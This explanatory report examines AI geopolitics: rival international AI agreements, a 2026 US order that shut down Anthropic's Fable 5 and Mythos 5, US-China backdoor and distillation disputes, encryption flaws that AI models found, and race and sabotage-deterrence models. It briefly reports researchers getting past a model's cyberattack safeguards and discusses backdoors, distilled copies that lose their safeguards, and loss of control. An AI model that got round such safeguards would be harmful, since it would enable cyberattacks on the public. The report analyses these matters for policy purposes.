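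The United States first objected to this kind of double membership in private. In August, Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter to the 34 countries that had signed a broader AI statement with the United States in June. The draft called Pax Silica "a commitment" that partners could not combine with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". It was undated, and Reuters could not establish whether the department would send it.

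By October the department was saying much the same in public. It told the Associated Press that Pax Silica could not trust a partner that was also "substantively engaging in initiatives" built on a rival vision of AI.

Much depends on how "substantively" is interpreted. Kazakhstan could argue that a signature and a few training courses don't meet that standard. China's claim to have ratified first implies that Kazakhstan had not ratified by 9 November, so the Kazakh government could leave the agreement unratified for months and see how serious Washington is. Ratifying would commit Kazakhstan to WAICO by treaty, while its promise to Pax Silica would remain non-binding.

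The United States has no legal claim against a partner that breaks a non-binding promise, but it could still attach conditions to the export of chips for the data centre valley, or approve the exports slowly. Dana Masalimova, a former Kazakh diplomat, told the Associated Press that "everyone is hedging", but that her country is in a "very precarious spot". Kazakhstan can bargain with its minerals and electricity, but a poorer country without either would find it much harder to sign agreements with both sides.

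### Japan, South Korea and Singapore

All three of these countries signed the first Pax Silica declaration, and they have since taken different approaches to the models themselves.

Japan's government agency for industrial technology selected Noetra, a venture with 44 investors, to develop AI models for robots, factories, transport and health care. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) considers this more promising than another national chatbot, because Japanese manufacturers have decades of production data that foreign rivals can't easily copy. Competing firms can benefit from each other's data without handing it over, because each trains a copy of the model inside its own plant and shares only what the model has learned. But Noetra doesn't expect its robotics model until around 2030, and it plans to train on about 27,500 Nvidia processors. Because Washington can restrict exports of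 those processors, it would still have leverage over a project meant to make Japan less dependent.

South Korea supports general-purpose models and makes domestic consortia compete for public backing. The science ministry reports that the research group Epoch AI added four Korean models from the first half of 2026 to its list of notable models. For all of 2025, the list had eight from South Korea, 35 from China and 59 from the United States, so South Korea's pace has not changed. Its models are not as good as the best American or Chinese ones. Its memory chips may protect it more than its models do, because American AI companies need those chips as much as Koreans need American processors.

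Capelouto lists Singapore among the governments and institutions that seem less worried than others about building localised models on Chinese AI. Downloading these models' open weights requires no agreement with Beijing. The State Department's October warning was about taking part in rival "initiatives", so as worded it doesn't obviously cover downloads. Downloading models is a less visible way to hedge than Kazakhstan's, and probably a safer one as long as Washington watches memberships more closely than software.

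### Is the world splitting into two blocs?

The October warning is the best evidence for a split. Experts who spoke to the Associated Press also think countries may not be able to choose freely for much longer. If Washington enforces its condition, hedging like Kazakhstan's could end quickly.

So far, though, the membership lists don't divide countries into two camps. On the latest counts, more than half of the UN's 193 members had signed neither document, even counting every EU country as covered by the EU's signature. Brazil took part in the G7's discussions in June as France's guest and was a founding member of WAICO in July, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*. The grouping of national AI strategies by their priorities doesn't match these lists either, since it puts China, India, Japan and Singapore in one cluster.

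WAICO membership also doesn't reliably show whose technology a country prefers. Chinese firms built Tanzania's national fibre network with Chinese state loans, and Tanzania signed the WAICO agreement on 31 July. Three days earlier, Capelouto had quoted Nkundwe Mwasaga, the head of Tanzania's ICT Commission, as saying that "America leads the pack" and that China was "just catching up". Mwasaga is developing a national model that start-ups can build on with either American or Chinese AI.

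The supply of AI is much closer to being split between two superpowers than AI diplomacy is. Brookings proposes that Europe, Japan and South Korea respond together by sharing computing centres, research and major training runs, though it accepts that they can't match either superpower. They would focus mainly on AI for factories, hospitals, power grids and railways, where a buyer may care more about which country's law governs the supplier than about the price.

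Brookings estimates that the effort would need several hundred billion dollars over several years, while existing European and national programmes can plausibly provide only tens of billions. Its best idea is to use existing government purchasing. EU public bodies buy about €2 trillion of goods and services a year, so 1 per cent would be €20 billion, twice the public money on offer for the EU's planned AI "gigafactories". Firm orders would let suppliers borrow and invest, much as early airline orders did for Airbus. Trade rules limit how far governments can favour particular countries' suppliers, but make exceptions for security.

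The record of such projects is mixed. Airbus had capital, customers and one company responsible for delivering aircraft. Gaia-X, a European plan for shared cloud services, had a standards association and little money, and never produced a competitor to the American cloud companies. Europe's governments still argue over who will host the computers and who will pay.

Even a successful coalition would solve only part of the security problem. A foreign government would find it harder to switch off Japanese robots and European hospital software, but hospitals could not use these products to learn which flaws a new American model had just found in their networks. To learn that, the coalition would still need early access to frontier models, or open-weight copies a few months later.

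Washington might also object to a joint Japanese, Korean and European project. The draft letter in August didn't name China, and Brookings points out that its wording about "duplicative" initiatives could cover such a project even if it had nothing to do with Beijing. If the State Department read the letter that way, some of America's closest allies would face the same choice as Kazakhstan without having joined a Chinese organisation.

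## Cases in which national policies collided

On 12 June 2026, a US government order led Anthropic to switch off two of its most capable models worldwide, so American allies lost access to them too. National policies collided in at least two other ways that year. China and the United States took security measures against each other's technology, and in December two American laboratories disclosed a discovery about encryption after first reporting it to the US government.

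The harm in these cases may have causes other than differences between countries' AI policies. Rivals can hurt each other while following identical policies, and a government can do a lot of damage by carrying out a sensible policy badly. These causes call for different remedies, so for each case it helps to ask what would have prevented the harm.

| Cause | What would have prevented the harm |
|---|---|
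| Differing policies | The same rules in both countries |
| Rivalry | More trust, because the same rules would have led to the same harm |
| Poor procedure | Better notice, evidence or exemptions, with the aim of the policy unchanged |

The invented dispute between Norvia and Calderra over publishing test results arose only from their differing policies, because neither government was hostile or careless. Real disputes usually involve some hostility or carelessness as well as differing policies.

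### The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They shared an underlying model, but Fable 5, which anyone could use, had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic offered it only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme that lets selected organisations use its models to find and fix software flaws. About 150 organisations in more than 15 countries had joined, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026).

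Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way past Fable's safeguards. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, describes a 24-hour scramble in which Amazon's chief executive reportedly took the findings to the treasury secretary. At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. The letter, quoted in a Bloomberg report carried by News Times as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), required Anthropic to have a licence to supply either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company disobeyed.

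Under American export rules, a foreign person is generally anyone who is neither a citizen nor a permanent resident, even if they live in the United States. A Canadian on a work visa at Anthropic's offices could no longer use a model she had helped build. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how access was restored.

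| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected defenders |
| 12 June | Lutnick requires licences, and Anthropic disables both models |
| 26 June | Lutnick lets a list of American organisations use Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's |
| 30 June | Lutnick withdraws the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide, while Anthropic is still negotiating Mythos 5 access for foreign partners |

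### How dangerous was the bypass?

Lutnick feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other hostile countries would use the models, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out the fullest version of the government's case, which David Sacks gave. Sacks said that a trusted partner had shown how to get past Fable's guardrails, that Anthropic refused a request to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the government used export controls only as a last resort. Officials also suspected that a China-linked group had already gained access to Mythos, according to one unnamed source in Albergotti's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (2026). Anthropic said that the White House had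 never raised this with the company, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026).

Anthropic gave a different account in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published that night. It said it had seen only a narrow bypass that turned up a few minor flaws, all of them already known. It later tested other models on the same tasks, and all of them, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could reproduce the report's single demonstration of an attack. If that is right, the order denied foreigners something they could already get from a Chinese company.

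Anthropic had a lot to gain from this conclusion. The government's case also doesn't depend entirely on how serious the first bypass was. A narrow bypass might lead to a broad one, and Anthropic itself expects that someone will eventually find a method that unlocks most of a model's hacking ability. Nobody can take back an attack tool once a foreign intelligence service has it, so there is a reasonable argument for stopping access first and investigating afterwards. The order also led Anthropic to train a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time, although it blocks more harmless programming requests too.

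This argument is weak because it applies to every comparable model. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking skills. In the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), four members of Congress from both parties asked Lutnick whether he had tested all models against the same standard. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee that the decision was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He pointed to the testing centre at NIST, but S&P Global's (2026) account of the hearing includes no results from that evaluation.

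### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick's order was based on the new assumption that a person abroad who types a question into Fable 5 receives an export from the United States. The model's weights stay on servers that Anthropic controls, and the user receives only the answer.

Several precedents count against the government. In opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department said that using cloud software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that companies have relied on these opinions ever since and that the department still has them on its website. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the department already had that power.

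The government has two ways to answer. One relies on distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on another model's outputs. If a rival could rebuild the model's abilities from enough outputs, then access might amount to handing over the technology slowly. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing because the rules don't treat ordinary software this way. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct a finished program's source code, but giving the program to a foreigner in the United States still doesn't count as exporting the code.

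Rozenshtein suggests a narrower argument, that some of Fable's answers are themselves controlled technology. If a user in Toronto asks Fable how to sort a list of names, nothing sensitive leaves the country. But if she gets it to write working code for a cyberattack, the answer might be information that export law already controls. This theory could justify blocking the second answer, but banning both also requires the claim that Anthropic's filters can't distinguish them. The legal dispute therefore depends on the factual dispute about the bypass.

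Even if using a model is an export, the order was unusually broad. One of the two rules Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence in particular countries, including China and Russia, but he also applied it to Canada and Britain. Mayer Brown accepts that public evidence about the models' hacking abilities supports a fear that hostile intelligence services could misuse them, but finds no precedent for using that fear to require licences for every foreigner in the world. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, and Rasser still considered the legal question unsettled in late July.

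### What the order cost allies

After weeks of negotiation, the EU received an offer of access to Mythos from Anthropic in early June, but lost it within days (Chatham House, *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals*, 2026). Britain got no exemption, even though its AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch. The British MP Al Carns says that hospitals, companies and researchers suddenly lost Fable 5 (Nolan, *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, 2026). The British government and the EU lobbied for exemptions (Chandler, *Anthropic Fable 5 Withdrawal Exposes Sovereign AI Risks*, 2026).

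The order also hurt the United States. Parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5, including, by one official's account, teams that attack the agency's own networks to find weaknesses. Lawfare reports that the Chinese company Zhipu released GLM-5.2 the day after the order and promoted it as a model without borders that anyone could download. European politicians called for AI that no foreign government could shut off. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton School told Nolan that such control might give Washington more leverage in the short term but encourage allies to depend on it less later.

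Poor procedure caused most of this harm. On 12 June Washington and its allies broadly wanted to let defenders use these models and to keep the models from hostile spies. Lutnick could have pursued that aim with a list of exempt organisations, as he did two weeks later, and with a few days' notice. Kessler confirmed that the State, Defense and Energy departments did not have to approve the letter, although they review ordinary licence applications. If they had reviewed it, someone from the State Department might have asked what would happen to the EU's new access. A person close to Anthropic also told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release, which makes a worldwide shutdown three days later look even more like a procedural failure.

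Better procedure would not have removed every conflict. When Mythos 5 came back, American organisations got it first. Even an excellent review could have put them first, because Washington and Brussels disagree about whether a French power company deserves the same trust as an American one.

The problem continued after the order ended. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic had not given Mythos 5.1 to Britain's institute for testing when the model came out on 1 September, although similar American bodies had received it. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* adds that the EU's cybersecurity agency did not have it either. The Financial Times described this as Anthropic's decision, so it is weak evidence about American policy, but it supports critics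 who say Britain's testing depends on companies' goodwill.

### Backdoors, robots and power inverters

The measures China and the United States took against each other are harder to document. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) gives a short account from the perspective of a security scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing. A Chinese national database of software vulnerabilities reported a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and the technology company Alibaba then banned its staff from using Claude. The Trump administration restricted imports of advanced Chinese humanoid robots and of internet-connected power inverters, which convert current from solar panels and batteries for use in the grid. Its officials also considered extra security reviews for Chinese AI models.

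Both governments have plausible worries. Someone abroad who controlled enough connected inverters might be able to disrupt a country's electricity supply. A programmer who asks Claude to fix some code sends that code to servers run by a foreign company.

It is much less clear what the Chinese database found. Xiao's English text uses the term "backdoor vulnerability", but the Chinese translation has a phrase meaning "implanted backdoor vulnerability". The extra word matters because programmers often leave vulnerabilities in software by accident, while an implanted backdoor is deliberate. Xiao gives no technical details showing which it was, and no evidence that Chinese robots or inverters contained anything similar.

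The measures directly hurt companies and their customers. American buyers have fewer robots and inverters to choose from, and Alibaba's programmers lost a useful tool, though that loss may be small, since Anthropic already forbids people in China to use its products. The political damage could be greater. In May Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed to begin official talks on AI, which would be the first since May 2024, and Xiao fears that a cycle of measures and countermeasures will undermine them. Xiao calls the measures reciprocal but doesn't show that either government was responding to the other, so both might have taken the same steps anyway.

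This case is poor evidence that differing policies are dangerous, because the two policies are so similar. Each government suspects that the other's connected technology may give a rival hidden access, and each is willing to see it restricted. If they signed a treaty with a common definition of suspicious technology, each could apply it to the other's products and the restrictions would stay. Rivalry explains most of the harm. Publishing the technical findings would help a little, since independent experts could then tell real backdoors from ordinary bugs.

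### Accusations of copying

Policy differences matter more in the dispute over copied models. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in the summer, and how close it came to the best American models shocked many people in Silicon Valley. Officials and commentators in Washington argued over whether Chinese companies had distilled American models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions, and China's commerce ministry accused the Americans of double standards and "AI hegemonism".

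Anthropic has often accused Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek of distilling its models. Similar performance doesn't prove distillation, because two laboratories can reach the same level independently. Records of systematic queries from many linked accounts would be better evidence. American companies hold those records, so a neutral government can't judge the accusation unless the companies share them. Xiao cites no such evidence on whether Kimi K3 was distilled.

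If the accusation is true, Chinese companies cheaply obtained research that American developers paid for, but if it is false, they could face sanctions for their own good work. Rivalry between the two countries raises the stakes either way, and their different practices in releasing models create a further security problem. American laboratories keep their most capable models closed, while leading Chinese laboratories publish their models' weights. A model distilled from Claude might not inherit Claude's safeguards, and criminals could use it once its weights were public.

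This problem arises because laboratories in one country usually keep their best models closed, while those in the other usually publish their weights. If they all kept their best models closed, distillation would mostly hurt their business. If they all published their weights, nobody would need to copy a model by asking it millions of questions, though criminals would have the models anyway. A common release policy could therefore reduce the incentive to copy or limit the damage, but it wouldn't necessarily make the world safer.

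### The weaknesses in encryption

In late 2026, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI were separately testing unreleased models when they found weaknesses in some of the cryptographic methods that protect the internet. Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement from the two companies on 5 December. The weaknesses are in the mathematics, so they affect every program that relies on those methods, however well written. The companies saw no immediate threat to the public.

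Anthropic and OpenAI had told the US government first about the encryption flaws their models found, then consulted it on what to disclose and when. On 2 December the NSA and two other federal bodies announced that American companies had made discoveries affecting encryption in current use, but that there was no immediate and widespread threat. The NSA's own notice that day called the discoveries "a significant threat". The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) notes that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements. Both could be true, since a threat can be significant without being immediate, but they gave a bank's security chief little idea of how fast to act. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that by 5 December the conflicting warnings had rattled markets, and the government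 and the companies were coordinating statements to calm people.

Britain learned more than the public did. The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026) that the United States had briefed the British cybersecurity agency, which confirmed that the discovery was new, valid and relevant to algorithms now in use. The American notices named no algorithm, so the agency could hardly have established this from them. The companies are also withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

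The most important step, replacing their encryption, is still open to other countries. The NSA recommends switching to post-quantum cryptography, methods designed to withstand future quantum computers. NIST's standards for it are public and use different mathematics that doesn't share the weaknesses. The Tavian government can follow the same advice as the Pentagon without knowing what the laboratories found.

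Without details of the weakness, a country must guess which systems to protect first or protect them all at once. Suppose Tavia runs a national payment system and exchanges secret messages with its embassies. If the weakness affected digital signatures, Tavia should protect the payment system first, because a forger could approve transfers. If it affected the way two computers agree on a secret key, the embassy messages would be more urgent, because a spy may have recorded them and could decipher them later. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish switching their own systems in the first half of 2027, but a poor country with thousands of old computers will probably need longer.

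A good reason not to tell everyone is that each government told makes a leak more likely. Suppose each government that learns the details has an independent 2 per cent chance of leaking them before most systems are safe. The risk of a leak is then 2 per cent if one government knows, about 18 per cent if ten know (1 − 0.98¹⁰), and about 55 per cent if forty know. Even Tavia might prefer not to be told if the alternative were telling forty governments, since a leak would help attackers everywhere.

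The stronger complaint is about who makes the choice. The Rupture Brief raises the concern that knowledge of where encryption fails is becoming restricted to two companies and the officials they consult. Those officials may also want less research. According to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (December 2026), the NSA asked both companies to pause such work and limit anything further to a small team. The companies announced no pause. They argue that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time, and that slowing down wouldn't stop adversaries from finding the same weaknesses.

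Nobody has yet reported an attack that used the weaknesses, so the known harm is mostly confusion, which the American agencies could have avoided by agreeing on one notice. Rivalry would give the US a reason to keep the details from China even if both had the same disclosure rules. Differing policies played a smaller part, but they help explain why the US government heard first. American developers already had arrangements for telling it about dangerous capabilities. Britain's testing depends on companies' consent, and the EU's strongest powers begin after a model goes on sale, so neither had a comparable claim to be told about research with unreleased models.

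A Chinese laboratory, rather than an American company, could find the next weakness. If it did, it would probably tell Beijing first, and American banks might have to replace their encryption without knowing which part had failed.

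## Whether differing policies feed a race

Rivalry did more harm than differing policies in several of these cases, but differing policies may make rivalry worse. If one government lets its companies skip precautions, its rivals may feel they have to do the same, and a careful country could end up in a race it never wanted.

### The security dilemma

Governments often can't protect themselves without making other states feel less secure and prompting them to respond, a problem known as the security dilemma. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gives the example of the British navy before the First World War. Britain needed a large fleet to keep its shipping lanes open, but that fleet could also seize German colonies and trade. Germany built a powerful navy of its own, which the British saw as a threat.

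The severity of the security dilemma depends on whether attacking is easier than defending and whether other states can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones.

| | Attack is easier | Defence is easier |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive and offensive preparations look alike | The most dangerous case, with arms races and a temptation to strike first | A milder dilemma |
| Others can tell them apart | No dilemma, but aggression is possible | The safest case |

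AI security policies fall into different parts of this table. Guarding model weights threatens nobody, and foreign governments can see that it is defensive. A model that finds software flaws is much more alarming, because attackers and defenders can both use it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that attackers have the advantage against power grids and water systems, where flaws can go unrepaired for years, and that frequently updated software, such as the Chrome browser, is more resilient. A government could therefore weaken the dilemma by getting utilities to install patches faster, without any agreement with its rivals.

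Officials who don't recognise the security dilemma make it worse. In 1949 the US secretary of state, Dean Acheson, told the Senate that the NATO treaty was aimed only at armed aggression, and compared anyone who felt threatened by it to the guilty man who flees when nobody is chasing him. American officials who regard their chip controls as purely defensive may likewise take China's complaints as a sign of guilt.

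But some rivals really are aggressive. Jervis points out that British leaders in the 1930s thought Hitler had limited grievances, and that their attempts to satisfy him "helped destroy Europe". A government has to judge whether its rival is frightened or ambitious, and a mistake in either direction can be disastrous.

None of this requires policies to differ. Two states with identical plans to build identical missiles can frighten each other.

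### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race to build the first powerful AI. The competitors are development teams, but they could equally be states. The model works like this:

- There are n teams. Each has a capability, c, drawn at random from the range 0 to μ. When μ is high, skill matters more than cutting corners.
- Each team chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
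- The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The model then finds the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone.

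Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. They all have the same information, so they all choose the same s. If one team then reduces its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by about ε/μ. Winning instead of seeing a rival win is worth s × e, so the expected gain is εse/μ. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case a disaster is now more likely by ε, which costs it ε/n. The gain equals the cost when

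s = μ ÷ (e × n)

If this is more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. With two teams, full enmity and μ = 1.5, each team chooses a safety level of 0.75, which leaves a 25 per cent risk of disaster.

The table gives the risk of disaster for μ = 1.5 under different assumptions about what the teams know. As before, safety can't exceed 1.

| What each team knows | Winner's level of safety | Two teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 1 |
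|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | μ ÷ en | 25% | 0% | 70% |
| Its own capability | Its capability ÷ (en − e + 1) | 50% | 33% | 75% |
| Everyone's capability | Its lead over the second team ÷ e | 52% | 30% | 75% |

In the model, enmity and extra competitors make the race more dangerous, although extra teams can reduce the risk if each team knows only its own capability and μ is high. More surprisingly, knowledge of the teams' capabilities also adds to the danger. If everyone's capability is public, a leader with a rival close behind takes very little care, whereas teams that don't know how close they are have no such reason to cut corners.

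Armstrong and colleagues' result is a reason for caution about publishing how many months one country's models are behind another's. It does not show that governments should hide their safety tests, because the information in the model is about capability, and no team can prove to the others that it is taking precautions. They also warn that secrecy can make it harder to build trust.

The model assumes a single finishing line, a huge prize for crossing it first, and precautions that always slow a team down. More complicated models can give different results. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, including a 2022 model by Stafford and colleagues. In that model, investing in safety can increase the overall risk because it encourages developers to deploy immature systems sooner.

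The most important assumption for comparing national policies is that all the teams have the same enmity and view of the danger. They race anyway, so giving every country the same policy would not necessarily prevent a race.

### Two states that disagree about the danger

A simpler example can show what disagreement adds. Calderra and Norvia are each developing a powerful AI, and each must choose care or speed. If they make the same choice, they are equally likely to win. If only one rushes, it wins. Only a winner that rushed could cause a disaster. The prize is worth 1, losing is worth 0, and a disaster would leave both states with −2.

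Suppose Calderra thinks a rushed AI has a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster. If it rushes alone, its expected payoff is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−2) = 0.1. If both states rush, its chance of winning halves, and its expected payoff falls to 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × (−2) = −0.25. Norvia puts the chance of disaster at only 2 per cent.

| Outcome for the state | Calderra (30% danger) | Norvia (2% danger) |
|---|---|---|
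| Both take care | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| It rushes alone | 0.1 | 0.94 |
| Both rush | −0.25 | 0.45 |
| It takes care while the other rushes | −0.6 | −0.04 |

Norvia does better by rushing, whatever Calderra does. Once Calderra realises this, it does better by rushing too, since −0.25 is better than −0.6. Calderra would much prefer that both took care, but taking care alone doesn't protect it from a Norvian disaster. In this case the difference between the two states does feed the race, because the less worried state's rushing leads the more worried one to rush too.

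This result depends on the assumption that a second rushing state doesn't add to the danger. If Calderra thought that rushing alongside Norvia would raise the risk of disaster from 30 per cent to more than 44 per cent, it would do better to stay careful.

If the two governments instead compare their evidence and agree on 2 per cent, both rush. They are then in a prisoner's dilemma, where each gets 0.45 instead of the 0.5 it would get if both were careful, but neither can gain by slowing down alone.

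If both states put the danger at 30 per cent, mutual care is stable, because a state that rushed alone would get 0.1 instead of 0.5. But mutual rushing is stable too. Jervis describes this kind of game as a stag hunt. The hunters would all prefer to stay at their posts and catch a stag, but one who expects another to chase a rabbit will chase one himself. At 30 per cent, Calderra should take care only if it thinks there is at least a 47 per cent chance that Norvia will. If it put the danger at 20 per cent, it would need to be 80 per cent sure that Norvia would take care. Below about 17 per cent, it would rush even if it were certain that Norvia would take care.

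To avoid a race, the governments have to agree that the danger is large, and each must have good reason to expect the other to act on that belief. Inspections can help with the second condition, as can splitting a large agreement into small steps so that neither side loses much if the other cheats. But if both governments put the danger at 2 per cent, both would rush, and inspections would only confirm it. Even in a prisoner's dilemma, players can benefit from cooperating if they expect to meet repeatedly, but an AI race may be decided only once.

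### Whether dropping rules makes a country safer

People often cite the need for speed in AI development as a reason not to regulate it. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country should drop safety oversight to win the AI race. This belief makes sense only if the resulting lead lasts, rules slow developers enough to matter, and coming first adds more security than rushing takes away.

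Abiri's best evidence is how quickly the American lead shrank. In January 2024 the top American model was 9.3 per cent ahead of the top Chinese one on Chatbot Arena, a ranking of chatbots. By February 2025 the lead was 1.7 per cent, although the United States had about ten times as much AI computing capacity as China and attracted nearly twelve times as much private AI investment in 2024. A general ranking may not show larger gaps in dangerous skills, but even in hacking, Britain's AI Security Institute measured a gap of only four to seven months.

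The evidence that rules don't slow developers is weaker. Companies in a British financial regulator's trial scheme won approval 40 per cent faster than usual, and the median American review of a new drug fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after a series of reforms. These examples show that good regulation can be faster than bad regulation, but not that it is faster than no regulation. One of Abiri's own examples suggests that rules do slow developers. To show that China is no "wild west", Abiri mentions that a compulsory security assessment delayed Baidu's chatbot, ERNIE Bot, by about six months. That delay equals most of the gap the British testers measured. Most leading Chinese models later got through the process within weeks, so such long delays may have been temporary.

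Abiri argues that if a country races ahead without safeguards, others will soon have the same capabilities. Criminals and hostile states would get tools for cyberattacks and biological weapons sooner, leaving every country more vulnerable.

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that lower safety standards weaken a country's own armed forces, even if no rival ever catches up. They note that the United States kept such standards during its nuclear arms race with the Soviet Union. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the atomic bomb, developed ways to decide how much risk the public should accept from nuclear power. He proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, close to the risks of everyday life. Engineers now rate safety-critical functions on a formal scale. The strictest level allows at most one failure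 in every 10,000 times a function is needed, and the loosest allows up to one in ten. Khlaaf and Myers West find no comparable numbers in AI laboratories' safety frameworks.

If an army uses a commercial language model to sort intelligence reports, any tampering with the model's training data could affect the army along with every other customer. The supplier might reassure officials with a "safety case". In defence, this term means a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. AI laboratories use it more loosely, so officials might approve a system that has only "a veneer of safety".

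This argument is persuasive about what can go wrong, because researchers have demonstrated several of these attacks in experiments. But Khlaaf and Myers West don't show that armies that adopt AI quickly do worse overall, and an army that waits for near-perfect software may also lose lives. Their doubt that neural networks could solve problems unlike those in their training data is also outdated, since this year's best models have carried out original security research. That progress makes their warning more urgent, because an attacker now needs less skill to find the weaknesses of a hastily approved system.

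### The case for keeping a lead

The race model contains a good argument for staying ahead. When every team's capability is public, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by enmity. If enmity is 1, a team that is 0.2 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.2, and a team that is 0.8 ahead chooses 0.8. A government that wants its developers to be careful therefore has a reason to want them well ahead of careless rivals.

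Jervis uses the American debate over whether to rush development of the hydrogen bomb to show that states which can survive being cheated don't have to react to every ambiguous sign of danger. Opponents of rushing thought the country was far enough ahead to be safe even if the Soviet Union gained a lead in developing it.

Even a short lead can be useful. If a new model can find flaws in hospital software, hospitals benefit from getting it a month before criminals do. Abiri's evidence that leads last only months doesn't count against this use.

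Abiri also considers several more ambitious arguments for speed. Democracies might need to build the most powerful AI first so that it reflects their values. Safety researchers might need access to the newest models to learn how they fail. The leader's advantage might grow as its AI helps to build better AI. Abiri replies that developers can lose control of their models, as Meta did when LLaMA's weights leaked in 2023. This risk is a reason to guard the weights, which a leading country can do without giving up its lead.

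The reply about research is better. After scientists met at Asilomar in California in 1975, they continued experiments on recombinant DNA under strict guidelines. Governments could similarly let researchers study a model before anyone may sell it. Abiri is least convincing on whether a lead could grow, because the main evidence comes from treaties on older weapons, which could not help design their own successors.

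A lead makes the world safer only if the leader uses it to take more care. A government that skips tests to protect its lead gives up the safety that justified having one. Governments may also overestimate their lead. Hatz describes Toby Ord's study of how Soviet spies got past the security of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Ord concluded that a team that put off its safety work until just before it built a powerful AI would have very little time for it, because rivals would be close behind.

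Rivals will also respond to a growing lead, because a state that becomes secure by being stronger than everyone else gives them good reason to fear it, even if it intends to be careful.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a major power would let a rival get far ahead in developing superintelligence, meaning AI that is vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. If one state were about to build it, its rivals would have to fear that the state would either lose control of it or use it to dominate them. They might disable the project before it succeeds. Their options would range from spying and covert sabotage to open cyberattacks and, in the extreme, strikes on data centres.

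The paper calls this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction between nuclear powers. If states expect any bid for dominance to fail, they have little reason to attempt one.

The example of Norvia and Calderra shows why this could work. Norvia puts the danger at 2 per cent and expects 0.94 from rushing alone. Suppose Calderra takes care but threatens to sabotage any rushed project, and successful sabotage would leave Norvia with nothing. If the sabotage would succeed more than about 47 per cent of the time, Norvia expects less than 0.5 from rushing, so it does better to take care. The threat can restrain even a government that isn't worried about a disaster, which inspections and shared evidence might never do. But Calderra must leave careful projects alone, because if it might sabotage those too, Norvia gains less from taking care and may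 rush after all.

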